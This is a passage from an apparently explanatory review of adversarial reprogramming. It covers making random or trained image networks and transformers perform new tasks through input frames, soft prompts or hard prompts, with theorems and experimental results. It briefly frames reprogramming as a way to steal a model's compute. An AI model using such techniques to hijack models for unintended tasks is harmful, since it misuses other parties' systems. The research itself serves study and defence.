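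Luck also seems to play a part. In some settings, some random networks yielded a good program and others yielded nothing useful. EfficientNet-B0, with a digit nearly half as wide as the frame, averaged 51.5% accuracy with a standard deviation of 45 points. Some averages were below the 10% expected from guessing digits at random, which can happen because the network can also output any of the 990 labels that don't stand for a digit. Since these runs differed only in their random numbers, either some random networks have no good program or the optimiser sometimes gets stuck. Englert and Lazić leave this question to future work.

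### A linear classifier does about as well

An accuracy of 90% on MNIST is slightly below what linear classifiers achieve. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, tested many standard methods on the raw pixels. A linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with flat boundaries, got 92.9% of the MNIST digits right. *Experimental Investigation of Time Series Classification using a Self-Pulsing Microring Resonator Network* (2025), a paper on optical computing, reports 92.0% for a linear classifier.

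At v = 0.046, all six random networks score below both of these figures. A linear classifier for 28 by 28 images in ten classes has only 7,850 adjustable numbers, compared with 150,528 in a program for a 224 by 224 colour image. It also needs far less computing for each digit, because it makes a single pass over the pixels. Somebody who wanted to steal computing power would therefore gain nothing by reprogramming one of these random networks to classify digits.

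The comparison is consistent with the claim that random networks can be reprogrammed. The weights and the label mapping are fixed, and the program is the same for every digit, so the network can reach 90% only if the program changes how it processes the digits. But the random network could be acting as little more than an adjustable linear classifier, as in the theorem, so the score isn't evidence that it already performs some powerful computation that the program only has to make use of.

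The best evidence that it sometimes does more is EfficientNet-B0's score of 95.1%, about two points above the linear support vector machine's. Five of the six trained networks tested in 2018 scored higher, from 95.3 to 97.5%.

### Clothes and Japanese characters

Englert and Lazić ran the same experiments on two harder datasets with the same format as MNIST. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and some of its classes are easily confused, such as shirts, coats and pullovers. Kuzushiji-MNIST (KMNIST) contains classical Japanese characters. The table gives the accuracies for blended programs.

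| Untrained network | Fashion-MNIST, v = 0.046 | Kuzushiji-MNIST, v = 0.046 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.0 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 63.4 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 76.3 | 62.1 |
| Inception V3 | 74.1 | 61.5 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 77.2 | 60.0 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 69.8 | 42.9 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the best average accuracy was 82.2%, from EfficientNet-B0 at v = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues report 83.9% for a linear support vector machine, so none of the random networks matched a linear classifier at any value of v.

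The best average on Kuzushiji-MNIST was 81.4%, again from EfficientNet-B0. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports 91.6% for a method that just compares each character with the four most similar training images. A small convolutional network trained from scratch reached 95.1%.

The random weights may not be what limits these programs. With freely learned biases, the random network that Williams and colleagues used did about as well on Fashion-MNIST as a fully trained one, but programs have much less control over the biases. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), which reports reprogramming random language-type networks, also calls random convolutional networks highly effective at extracting visual features. It cites early work in which a linear layer trained on such features rivalled fully trained networks.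 A reprogrammer with a fixed label mapping can't add a trained layer, so a random network may contain more useful information than these programs extract.

### What nobody has proved or tested

Englert and Lazić's theorem settles expressivity only in a narrow case, and its restrictions matter in practice. It covers two-layer networks, whereas the networks in the experiments have dozens of layers. It also requires the width to be at most the input dimension, because the proof solves the equations for the biases exactly. Wider networks might also have good programs, since the unhelpful neurons only need sufficiently negative biases, but nobody has proved this.

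The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent would find the program used in the proof, or an equally good one. The proof obtains that program by solving a set of equations using full knowledge of the weights. Gradient descent did find working programs in the experiments, but for deep networks that the theorem doesn't cover. More has been proved about ordinary adversarial examples. Englert and Lazić cite a 2021 proof by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri that a single gradient step is enough to fool random ReLU networks of any constant depth, though this proof concerns one input at a time and a program has to work for all of them at once.

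Englert and Lazić suggested experiments with harder target tasks and with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with the architecture used in language models. No such experiments on untrained networks seem to have appeared since. Researchers have mostly used reprogramming to adapt pretrained models. For example, *Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting* (2024) works with pretrained ResNets and vision transformers, and *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (2025) works with CLIP, a pretrained model that links images and text.

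*Pixels over Symbols* (2026), a study of models of human cognition, provides the closest recent evidence. It replaced a pretrained image network with a frozen random one and trained the rest of the system as usual, on tasks involving the category, identity and position of what the images showed. Validation accuracy fell from 77.1% to 59.6%, and the models barely learned the tasks. This wasn't reprogramming, because the later parts of the system had trainable weights. Those weights should have made learning easier, so the result is a bad sign for programs on harder tasks. But the random network used its library's default starting values, and if its batch-normalisation layers were inactive, the test may have understated what a random network can do.

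## How much can a prompt make a frozen transformer compute?

The theory of reprogramming is more developed for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, than for image networks. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that almost every very simple transformer with random weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function if given a suitable prompt. However, their prompt contains the training examples for the task, and the numbers in it grow without limit as the approximation becomes more accurate. Nobody has proved anything as strong about a trained language model. There are also simple tasks that no prompt can make a one-layer transformer do.

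A transformer receives its input as tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. A soft prompt is extra vectors placed in front of these embeddings. The reprogrammer can choose any numbers for them, so they don't have to match real words. The prompt is the same for every input, like the frame around an image. A related method, prefix-tuning, inserts learned vectors into every attention layer instead of only at the input.

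### How attention mixes a prompt with an input

In an image network, a program works like a set of extra biases. In a transformer, the prompt and the input meet in the attention layers, where each token collects information from the others. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token x, it takes the dot product of x's query with the key of every token j, including x itself. This gives a score sⱼ, and the layer turns the scores into weights:

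weightⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₗ)

The output for x is a weighted average of all the values, with positive weights that add up to 1. Most transformers run several of these attention computations, called heads, side by side, then pass each token separately through a small feed-forward network. They repeat this in many layers.

Now put a prompt P in front of an input X. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, split what x collects into two parts:

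Att(x, [P, X]) = λ · Att(x, X) + (1 − λ) · Att(x, P)

Here Att(x, X) is the attention output for x over the input alone, Att(x, P) is the output over the prompt alone, and λ is the share of the attention weight that falls on the input. So the prompt can shrink the input's contribution and add a vector, but it can't change the relative weights of the input tokens. Suppose x gives two input tokens weights of 75% and 25%. If a prompt vector gets half of the total weight, the input tokens get 37.5% and 12.5%, which is still a ratio of three to one.

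*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) centres on this limit. With a soft prompt, the limit holds strictly only in the first layer. The prompt changes that layer's output, so later layers compute queries and keys from altered tokens, and the attention proportions can change there.

### Three meanings of "universal"

Researchers often call prompting universal, but this can mean three things:

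1. Somebody can build a transformer that has a suitable prompt for every function in some large class.
2. Almost every transformer with random weights has such prompts.
3. A particular trained transformer has them.

We can learn little from a proof about a specially built transformer about the language model somebody wants to reprogram, just as the existence of programmable computers doesn't make a pocket calculator programmable.

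### Transformers built to be prompted

Wang and colleagues built a transformer that can be prompted to approximate any Lipschitz function, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The functions map a sequence of m tokens, each with d values, to a sequence of the same size. The proof rounds every value to a grid with spacing δ, which leaves δ^(−dm) possible inputs and as many possible outputs, so there are only finitely many functions between them. Each function gets its own prompt, and the transformer looks up the output for each combination of prompt and input.

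The prompt needs about m · δ^(−dm) vectors to give each function in the class its own serial number. For m = 2 tokens with d = 4 values each and a grid spacing of δ = 0.1, that is 200 million vectors. The weights must also store the answers for every function in the class, so this transformer is an enormous look-up table.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) use a much simpler construction in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showing that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. For sequence-to-sequence functions, their transformer's depth grows linearly with sequence length, according to a survey by Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* The word "pretrained" in Petrov, Torr and Bibi's title is a bit misleading, because their proof chooses the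 weights to suit prompting. The prompts are also very long. For an error of ε and an input with p dimensions, the length is at most 1/ε raised to a power that can grow as p².

That figure comes from *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which uses a different construction for smooth functions. The prompt contains the weights of a second neural network, and a fixed seven-layer transformer runs that network. A weight matrix W of rank r is a sum of r products ũuᵀ, so the prompt lists the r pairs of vectors u and ũ, along with the layer they belong to. Given a data vector z, the transformer computes each u · z, multiplies it by the matching ũ, and adds the products to get Wz. It then applies the relu and writes the result as a new token, which is the input to the second network's next layer. Running a network with L layers therefore takes L generated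 tokens.

To approximate a β-times differentiable function of p variables with a largest error of ε, Nakada and colleagues' theorem requires a prompt of about ε^(−p/(2β)) vectors, ignoring logarithms. With ten variables, halving the error takes 32 times as many vectors if β = 1 but only twice as many if β = 5. But each vector must have more than 17β^(p+1) · 3ᵖ · p dimensions, which is about 10 million for β = 1 and 490 trillion for β = 5. The attention layers also use ReLU instead of the usual exponential weights.

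They go further by replacing the relu in the transformer's first feed-forward layer with a specially designed function. A prompt of fixed length is then enough to approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. For functions of one variable, their formula gives a prompt length of 2,592 vectors. This works only because the entries are real numbers with unlimited precision, so a fixed number of them can hold any amount of information. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) similarly argues that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

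These constructions prove that the transformer design doesn't rule out universal prompting, but some are wildly impractical. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a prompt the construction in a related proof by Hu and colleagues would need to memorise two input–output pairs of two tokens each. With embeddings the size of those in BERT-base, a well-known language model from 2018, the prompt would need more than 10^(10^640) values, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the universe.

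### Storing examples in a random transformer

Hsu and Lai draw the network's weights at random from a normal distribution instead of designing them. Their network has one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The input is a single token containing a point x, and the output is one number, which should be close to f(x) for some target function f. The reprogrammer has n labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each yᵢ is f(xᵢ) plus noise, and makes one prompt vector pᵢ from each example.

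The prompt makes the network imitate the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a statistical method from 1964. It predicts the value at x by averaging the labels, with more weight on nearby examples:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) yᵢ / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)

The function exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) is called a Gaussian kernel, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The formula already looks a lot like attention, with the labels as values. So the reprogrammer only has to make the attention scores match the exponents, which expand to

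−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h² = −‖x‖²/2h² + x · xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h²

The term −‖x‖²/2h² is the same for every example, so it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, leaving a linear function of x plus a constant.

An attention score has the same form. The network embeds x as (x, 1, 0, …, 0), so its score for the prompt vector pᵢ works out as x · (Apᵢ) + a · pᵢ, where the matrix A and the vector a come from the fixed query and key weights. The prompt vector contributes the value v · pᵢ, where v comes from the fixed value weights. Each prompt vector therefore has to satisfy

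- Apᵢ = xᵢ/h²
- a · pᵢ = −‖xᵢ‖²/2h² + β
- v · pᵢ = yᵢ

The equations for A and a store the example's position, and the one for v stores its label. The input token also attends to itself, but the kernel formula has no term for this. Adding the extra number β to every prompt score multiplies the prompt's weights by e^β, so a large β makes the token's attention to itself negligible.

If x has D coordinates, these are D + 2 linear equations, and the number of unknowns is the width of the network. A solution exists for every possible example if the rows of A together with a and v are linearly independent. This is Hsu and Lai's rank condition, which requires a width of at least D + 2. Random weights meet it with probability 1, because a random vector almost never lies in the space spanned by the others. The argument still works if the embedding and output layers are random too. As in Englert and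 Lazić's proof for two-layer networks, the reprogrammer has to know the weights but doesn't have to run an optimiser.

### A prompt with two examples

In a tiny case with hand-picked weights, x is a single number, the width is 3, and A, a and v extract the first, second and third entries of a vector. With h² = ¼, the equations turn the example x = 0, y = 2 into the prompt vector (0, β, 2), and x = 1, y = 6 into (4, β − 2, 6).

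For the input x = 1, the example at x = 0 has score β and the example at x = 1 has score β + 2. The second example gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the first, and the kernel estimate is 5.52. The input token's score for itself is 2 and its value is 0, so it lowers the average.

| Shift β | Network's output at x = 1 | Kernel estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.94 | 5.52 |
| 5 | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| 10 | 5.52 | 5.52 |

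### How long the prompt has to be

With more examples, the reprogrammer can use a smaller bandwidth and capture finer detail. Hsu and Lai set h = n^(−1/(2α+d)) and prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the expected squared error shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−2α/(2α+d))

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth f is, with α = 1 for Lipschitz functions, and d is the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. Points on the surface of a ball have d = 2, even though each has three coordinates. Apart from the logarithms, no method that learns from n noisy examples can guarantee a faster rate for all such functions.

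Ignoring logarithms, the error bound for α = 1 and d = 2 falls as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 4 times as many prompt vectors. For d = 10 it falls as n^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as many. The full bound also contains the factor (log n)^(1+3d/2), which for d = 10 is the sixteenth power of log n. At a million prompt vectors this factor is about 10^18, while n^(−1/6) is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful there. The method may do much better than the bound.

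In this construction the prompt holds everything specific to the task, and the transformer supplies only a rule for averaging. Anyone with the same n examples could use the kernel formula directly, so reprogramming the transformer is possible but has no advantage. The same was true of the random image networks that did no better than a linear classifier.

### Constructed prompts against trained ones

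Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a fixed smooth function on a sphere, with random noise between −1 and 1 added to the labels. They used networks of width 256 and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The constructed prompts did almost exactly as well as the kernel estimator, and the error fell roughly as the theory predicts.

They also trained prompts with an optimiser. When only the attention weights were random, the trained prompts improved slightly faster with length than the constructed ones, so the construction isn't the best possible. When the embedding and output layers were also random, the trained prompts learned nothing meaningful. At small n they did even worse than a network with trained weights and no prompt, which can only compute a linear function plus a constant. The constructed prompts still matched the kernel estimator in these networks. This is an unusually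 clear failure of trainability, because the researchers had already constructed a good prompt that the optimiser didn't find. They attribute the failure to the scale of the random weights, which makes the attention scores too large for gradient methods to handle.

Results on larger untrained transformers are mixed. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefix-tuning worked well on the trained GPT-2, but on an untrained GPT-2 it barely beat always guessing the most common label. The theorem doesn't cover GPT-2, which has many layers, so we can't use it to determine whether good prefixes for the untrained model don't exist or are just hard to find. However, Wang and Lin (2025), cited by Hsu and Lai, found that trained prompts can make randomly initialised transformers memorise finite datasets.

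### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang and colleagues also proved that prompting can fail on a dataset of only two examples. Their source model is a single transformer layer, including the feed-forward part. Each input has two tokens, and both inputs end with the same token, x₀. For example i, the layer computes the following at x₀ before the feed-forward step:

x₀ + λᵢaᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)b

Here aᵢ is the attention output at x₀ if x₀ attended only to the input tokens, and b is the output if x₀ attended only to the prompt. The vector b is the same in both examples because x₀ and the prompt are the same.

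We can choose the examples so that a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and the correct answers require no change to x₀ in either direction. In example 1, b has to cancel λ₁a₁, so it must point partly against a₁. In example 2, nothing else points along a₁, so b must have no component in that direction. No vector satisfies both conditions. A longer prompt doesn't help, because the layer reduces the whole prompt to b. Larger prompt vectors don't help either, because λ₁ is never exactly zero.

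The researchers built three datasets of this kind with vectors of ten entries. Beyond a certain prompt length, adding vectors didn't reduce the error. Fine-tuning the feed-forward layer brought the error almost to zero, and so did LoRA, which trains a small change to the weights.

The original theorem assumes a single head and full-rank value matrices, which isn't realistic. In BERT-base, each head's value matrix has rank 64 in a space of 768 dimensions. Meyer and colleagues removed the full-rank assumption and extended the result to several heads and to approximate answers. They conclude that when two inputs share a token, the outputs that prompts can reach in one layer form little more than a hyperplane, a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the whole space.

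### How many answers fit in a prompt

Deeper transformers avoid this particular problem, but a counting argument still limits what a prompt can make them do. For any given transformer, trained or not, Meyer and colleagues ask how many arbitrary input–output pairs a prompt can make it reproduce. They assume that no token vector, in the prompt or elsewhere, is longer than r, which gives the transformer a finite Lipschitz constant L. This constant limits how much a small change in the prompt can change the output.

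If two prompts are close enough together, their outputs differ by less than the permitted error ε, so they count as one. With m_p prompt vectors of d entries each, that leaves at most about (3Lr/ε)^(d·m_p) prompts that differ in any way that matters. For k pairs with answers of m tokens, there are at least about (r/3ε)^(dmk) clearly different lists of answers. Once the lists outnumber the prompts, some lists are out of reach. This happens when

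k > (m_p/m) × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

Beyond this point, the share of lists that a prompt can store falls exponentially as k grows. The number of pairs that a prompt can reliably store therefore grows at most in proportion to its length. For example, the limit is about 36 pairs when L = 1,000, the permitted error is 1% of r, each answer has ten tokens and the prompt has 100 vectors. The limit depends only weakly on L, and multiplying L by a billion would raise it to only about 95 pairs.

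This limit applies to arbitrary answers, as does the count of ways to label 60,000 images. A very short prompt can still get a language model to translate a thousand sentences into French.

Meyer and colleagues also prove that the number of pairs has an upper limit, and this limit holds however long the prompt is. Attention takes averages, so the effect of a very long prompt depends on the proportion of its vectors in each region of the space. If the vectors have bounded length and the output needs only limited precision, the number of different mixtures of vectors that produce distinguishable outputs is finite.

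The paper presents this as the first formal proof that transformers get worse with long contexts, which engineers had already observed. The ceiling is much too high to explain those observations, though. For small errors, it is at least roughly (2Lr)^d. Even if 2Lr were only 10, a model with 768 dimensions would have a ceiling of more than 10^768 pairs. The limit that grows with prompt length is far more relevant.

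### Why these theorems don't contradict each other

A prompt can make a random one-layer network approximate any smooth function but can't make a one-layer transformer fit two examples. These results are compatible because they hold under different assumptions.

| Result | Which transformer | Prompt vectors | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, universality | one built for the purpose | a huge number | approximates every Lipschitz function on sequences |
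| Nakada and colleagues | one built for the purpose | sizes grow with accuracy | approximates every smooth function |
| Hsu and Lai | almost every random one with a single attention layer | sizes grow with accuracy | approximates every smooth function of one token, with one number as output |
| Wang and colleagues, limitation | any single layer that meets mild conditions | any number, any size | can't fit some pair of examples |
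| Meyer and colleagues | any given one | bounded size | can't reach most long lists of arbitrary answers |

The shape of the input matters most for the two one-layer results. In Hsu and Lai's network, the token that attends to the prompt is the input itself. Different inputs have different queries, so they collect different information from the same prompt, and the reprogrammer can let that information outweigh everything else. In the two-example dataset, the attending token is the same in both examples and collects the same vector b, so only the other input token distinguishes them. If the prompt outweighs that token, the two outputs become identical, and if it doesn't, the token adds the unwanted vector a₁ or a₂. The required output also matters, because Hsu and Lai need only one number to be right, whereas the two-example dataset fixes a whole vector.

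Meyer and colleagues' ceiling doesn't apply to Hsu and Lai's construction because of the magnitude of its prompt vectors. In the basic version, their magnitude may have to grow as n^(2/(2α+d)), which is the square root of n for α = 1 and d = 2. If it had a fixed limit, h couldn't shrink below a certain value, because the equations contain xᵢ/h², and adding examples would no longer reveal finer detail. The limit that grows with prompt length fits the construction well, since each vector stores exactly one example. Nakada and colleagues also use numbers that grow, in the part of each vector that marks its position in the prompt.

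The order of "for every" and "there exists" also matters. Wang and colleagues' universality theorem shows that once the accuracy and the class of functions are fixed, one can build a transformer that has a prompt for every function in the class. The results on limits show that for an existing transformer, there is a task that no prompt can make it perform. Both can be true, just as a builder can make a shelf long enough for any given collection of books even though every shelf is too short for some collection.

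### What about a given trained transformer?

Hsu and Lai's construction works for any weights that meet the rank condition, so anyone with access to the weights of a trained network as simple as theirs can check whether it applies. Real language models have many layers and heads, feed-forward networks, and layer normalisation, all of which Hsu and Lai leave to future work. Layer normalisation could be a particular problem because it rescales vectors to a standard size, while the construction relies on ever larger ones.

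Large vectors seem to help in practice. Wang and colleagues trained a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The prompt's overall size, measured by its spectral norm, kept growing until the training loss levelled off. They also proved that if every block in a transformer shrinks differences between its inputs, no prompt of limited size can make the transformer give two different inputs the same output. This may partly explain why trained soft prompts tend to be larger than the embeddings of real tokens.

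In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a network trained on many tasks as a Bayesian predictor, which assigns a probability to each possible task and updates those probabilities as it processes its input. A prompt acts as evidence about the task. This view gives criteria for when an ideal prompt exists, and it implies some limits that only changing the weights can overcome.

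Coin flips show how such a limit can arise. Suppose a network has learned to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 100% heads, all equally likely. A prompt with mostly heads makes it expect a coin that favours heads. But if the target task uses coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, no series of flips leaves an ideal predictor with exactly those two possibilities, because more evidence only narrows its beliefs around a single value. This argument applies most directly to prompts made of real tokens, since soft prompts aren't restricted to flips that could really occur. Whether prompts mostly draw on skills that a language model already has is a separate, empirical question.

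### When the prompt must consist of real tokens

Most people who use a language model through a website can only type text, so they have to use hard prompts, which consist of tokens from the model's vocabulary. Every limit on soft prompts also applies to hard prompts, because a soft prompt can always copy the embeddings of real tokens.

Hard prompts also face a limit that doesn't depend on the size or precision of any vector. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of exactly 20 tokens, but there are 50,000 times as many ways to answer 21 questions with one token each. If the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt produces only one list of answers, so for any transformer there are some lists that no 20-token prompt can produce.

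Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a general result of this kind. They allow the prompt's length to grow as any fixed power of the answer length, and show that for some sets of questions no transformer has a good enough prompt for every possible set of answers. They find problems at both extremes of length:

- If a model can't do a long task without a prompt, a prompt much shorter than the task will probably not fix this.
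- If the prompt is much longer than the task, the model will probably give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and the same last token.

Prompts whose length is proportional to the task can avoid both problems, at least for certain transformers and tasks. Short instructions can still be useful despite the result about short prompts, because Yu and colleagues measure success by the probability the model gives to one exact answer, whereas someone who asks for an essay will accept any of a vast number of essays.

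Finding a good hard prompt is also difficult. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also quickly solve a large family of famously hard search problems. This result concerns the worst case, and in practice search methods often find useful prompts. With soft prompts, an optimiser can at least follow a gradient.

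The extra freedom of soft prompts may not help much with storing arbitrary pairs. Meyer and colleagues point out that listing the pairs in the prompt already takes a length proportional to their number, and that no encoding can make the length grow more slowly. On real tasks, the extra freedom can make a large difference. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks hard prompts below learned vectors at the input, and those below learned vectors in every layer. Its experiments support the second comparison, since performance dropped significantly when the researchers trained only the input vectors. Longer prefixes helped up to about 200 vectors for summarising text but only up to 10 for describing tables, and performance then fell slightly.

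### Random transformers with trained embeddings

A random transformer can do much better if the reprogrammer can change how it encodes each token. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas froze the random attention and feed-forward weights of two-layer transformers and trained only the input embeddings and the final layer that turns vectors back into tokens. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts for networks of width 1,024 and 16.

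| Task | Random, 1,024 | Random, 16 | Fully trained, 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Finding the value paired with a marker in a list | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100.0 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

Wide random transformers solved all four tasks, and narrow ones did much worse. Zhong and Andreas's explanation is that the trained embeddings steer the computation into a small subspace where the random weights happen to perform the task. A wide network has more such subspaces. The random networks also developed some of the same attention patterns as fully trained ones.

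This is reprogramming in the broad sense of changing the input and output maps around a fixed model, but it allows far more than a prompt does. A prompt adds the same vectors to every input without changing the input's own tokens. Trained embeddings give each token in the vocabulary a new vector, and therefore a new query, key and value. They can change how much attention one input token gets relative to another in the first layer, which no prompt can do. For addition modulo 199, embedding the numbers alone requires more than 200,000 adjustable values.

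The trained output layer adds more freedom, but it isn't always necessary. With only the embeddings trained, the networks reached 100% accuracy on three of the tasks. The exception was modular addition, where they got 68.3% of the training examples right but only 1.2% of the test examples. Training only the output layer didn't reach near-perfect accuracy on any task.

Even with this freedom, random transformers are poor at storing arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas tested networks of width 128 on 262,144 random associations, each linking a pair of numbers to a third. The fully trained network memorised 80.5% of them, or 2.9 bits per trainable parameter, while the random one memorised 4.5%, or 0.4 bits. On children's stories, random transformers with trained embeddings learned to write grammatical sentences that mostly made no sense.

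## Does training on one task help or block reprogramming for another?

Training usually makes a network easier to reprogram, even for an unrelated task, but the training data matter a great deal. A reprogrammed AlexNet can correctly classify 97.2% of handwritten Chinese digits if it was trained on ImageNet photographs, but only 49.1% if it was trained on MNIST digits. Englert and Lazić proved that, for a simple kind of network, long training can prevent reprogramming for some target tasks, although swapping the labels often solves the problem. Nobody seems to have shown that longer training makes practical networks harder to reprogram.

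### Fourteen reprogramming tasks

Zheng and colleagues made the most direct comparison of source tasks, testing 14 combinations of network, source task and target task. The networks were AlexNet, EfficientNet and CWNet, a small convolutional network from earlier work on digit images. The source tasks were ImageNet, MNIST and handwritten Chinese digits, and the target tasks were MNIST, Chinese digits and CIFAR-10. Four of the combinations used untrained networks.

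Zheng and colleagues trained each program, a frame around the target image, for 100 passes through the data. They kept only the first ten output scores of the ImageNet networks, so every network had ten possible answers.

AlexNet appears with every source task, which makes it possible to hold the architecture fixed. The table gives its reprogramming accuracy.

| What AlexNet trained on | Target: Chinese digits | Target: MNIST digits |
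| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | 97.2 | 90.1 |
| The other kind of digits | 49.1 | 21.8 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 28.7 | 20.5 |

Training on photographs was by far the better preparation for reading digits. Training on Chinese digits was no real help with MNIST, because with 1,000 test images the difference between 21.8% and 20.5% could easily be chance. CWNet gave almost the same results as AlexNet, with 45.3% on Chinese digits after training on MNIST and 19.1% on MNIST after training on Chinese digits.

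The researchers had expected reprogramming from one set of digits to another to be the easy case, but it kept failing however they tuned the optimiser.

### Why the similar task didn't help

A similar source task might help if the network already gave the target images roughly the right labels. To check this, Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy before training the program, with only zeros around each image. Accuracy was between 2.5% and 14.3% in all 14 cases. The networks put nearly all the images into one or a few classes because most of each padded image is blank. AlexNet trained on ImageNet had the lowest initial accuracy, 2.5% on Chinese digits, but reached 97.2% with the trained program.

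The two digit-recognition tasks are also less alike than they sound. The Chinese character for four looks nothing like a 4, and a classifier can learn to tell ten shapes apart without learning anything about quantity.

Zheng and colleagues propose that reprogramming works when the source model computes a complex function and the target task is simple. They cite research showing that when a large network learns a small, easy dataset, its layers represent the data in much the same way and some hardly affect the output. AlexNet would then be a large network computing a simple function, with little that a program could use. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it in their own networks.

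The experiment also changed several other things along with the subject matter of the images:

- ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, MNIST has 60,000 and the set of Chinese digits has 7,000.
- ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the digit datasets have ten, so the ImageNet networks had to learn far more distinctions.
- The ImageNet weights came ready-made. Zheng and colleagues trained the digit networks themselves, with ten passes in batches of ten images. That is 60,000 steps on MNIST but only 7,000 on Chinese digits.
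- They padded small images with zeros, so the digit networks had apparently only ever received blank borders. The program goes exactly where those networks had learned to expect nothing.

The network trained on Chinese digits did worst, and it also had the least data and the fewest training steps. Part of the gap between 49.1% and 21.8% comes from the target task, since MNIST was the harder target for the ImageNet networks too.

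Training AlexNet on 7,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and then trying to reprogram it would help separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have done this. If it were as hard to reprogram as the digit networks, the amount and variety of the data would matter more than what the images show.

### Scrambled digits

Elsayed and colleagues had already tested whether reprogramming relies on the source and target images looking alike. They scrambled the pixels of the MNIST digits, which destroys every stroke and loop, and trained new programs for the same six ImageNet classifiers. The pixels have to be rearranged the same way in every image, because otherwise the digits would differ in little more than their amount of ink. Accuracy was 96.8% to 97.2%, compared with 95.0% to 97.5% for normal digits, and four of the six networks did slightly better on the scrambled version.

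So the networks don't need to recognise digits by curves and corners learned from photographs. They also don't need neighbouring pixels to be related, as those in photographs are.

The researchers concluded that transfer of knowledge between the two kinds of data doesn't explain reprogramming, but this goes a bit too far. A scrambled digit looks like a patch of speckle, and filters trained on photographs, which contain plenty of texture, may respond differently to different kinds of speckle. Training might also simply leave the weights at a useful scale, which would help with any input. Testing scrambled digits on untrained networks with well-scaled signals could help separate these two explanations, but the 2018 experiments used only normal digits for the untrained networks.

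MNIST is also an easy test. A linear classifier ignores pixel positions, so it gets 92 to 93% of the digits right whether or not the pixels are scrambled. Only the last four or five percentage points require more than a linear classifier. A scrambled version of CIFAR-10 would have been more informative.

On harder tasks, the resemblance between source and target images does seem to affect how much the program helps. After fitting their linear readout to an ImageNet ResNet-18, Li and colleagues also trained the input pattern for 20 passes. In the version that lays the pattern over the whole image, this extra training raised accuracy on photographed house numbers from 60.6% to 84.7% and on traffic signs from 75.9% to 84.5%, but it didn't improve accuracy on pet breeds or CIFAR-10 photographs. Those two sets are more like the ImageNet images, so the network's outputs already contained most of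 what the readout could use.

### A theorem about training that blocks reprogramming

The theorem in Englert and Lazić's paper about trained networks concerns the same two-layer architecture as their result on random weights. This time, both layers learn to separate two classes, 1 and −1, and the network can have any width. The training data must be orthogonally separable, which means that

- any two inputs from the same class have a positive dot product
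- any two inputs from different classes have a dot product of zero or less.

A small example that meets the condition is a dataset with one input from each class, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Real images don't meet it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no dot product can be negative, so the condition would hold only if two images from different classes never had a bright pixel in the same place.

The theorem also assumes idealised training, in which the optimiser takes infinitely small steps, never stops, and minimises the logistic or exponential loss. Both losses keep falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers. At the start, each neuron's output weight must have the same magnitude as its vector of input weights. For each class, at least one neuron that pushes the output the right way must also switch on for at least one example.

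Under these conditions, no output weight ever changes sign. A neuron with a positive output weight moves towards the class 1 examples that activate it and away from the class −1 examples that activate it. Because the data is orthogonally separable, moving towards one class 1 example never moves the neuron away from another or closer to a class −1 example. Englert and Lazić prove that the network eventually classifies every training example correctly.

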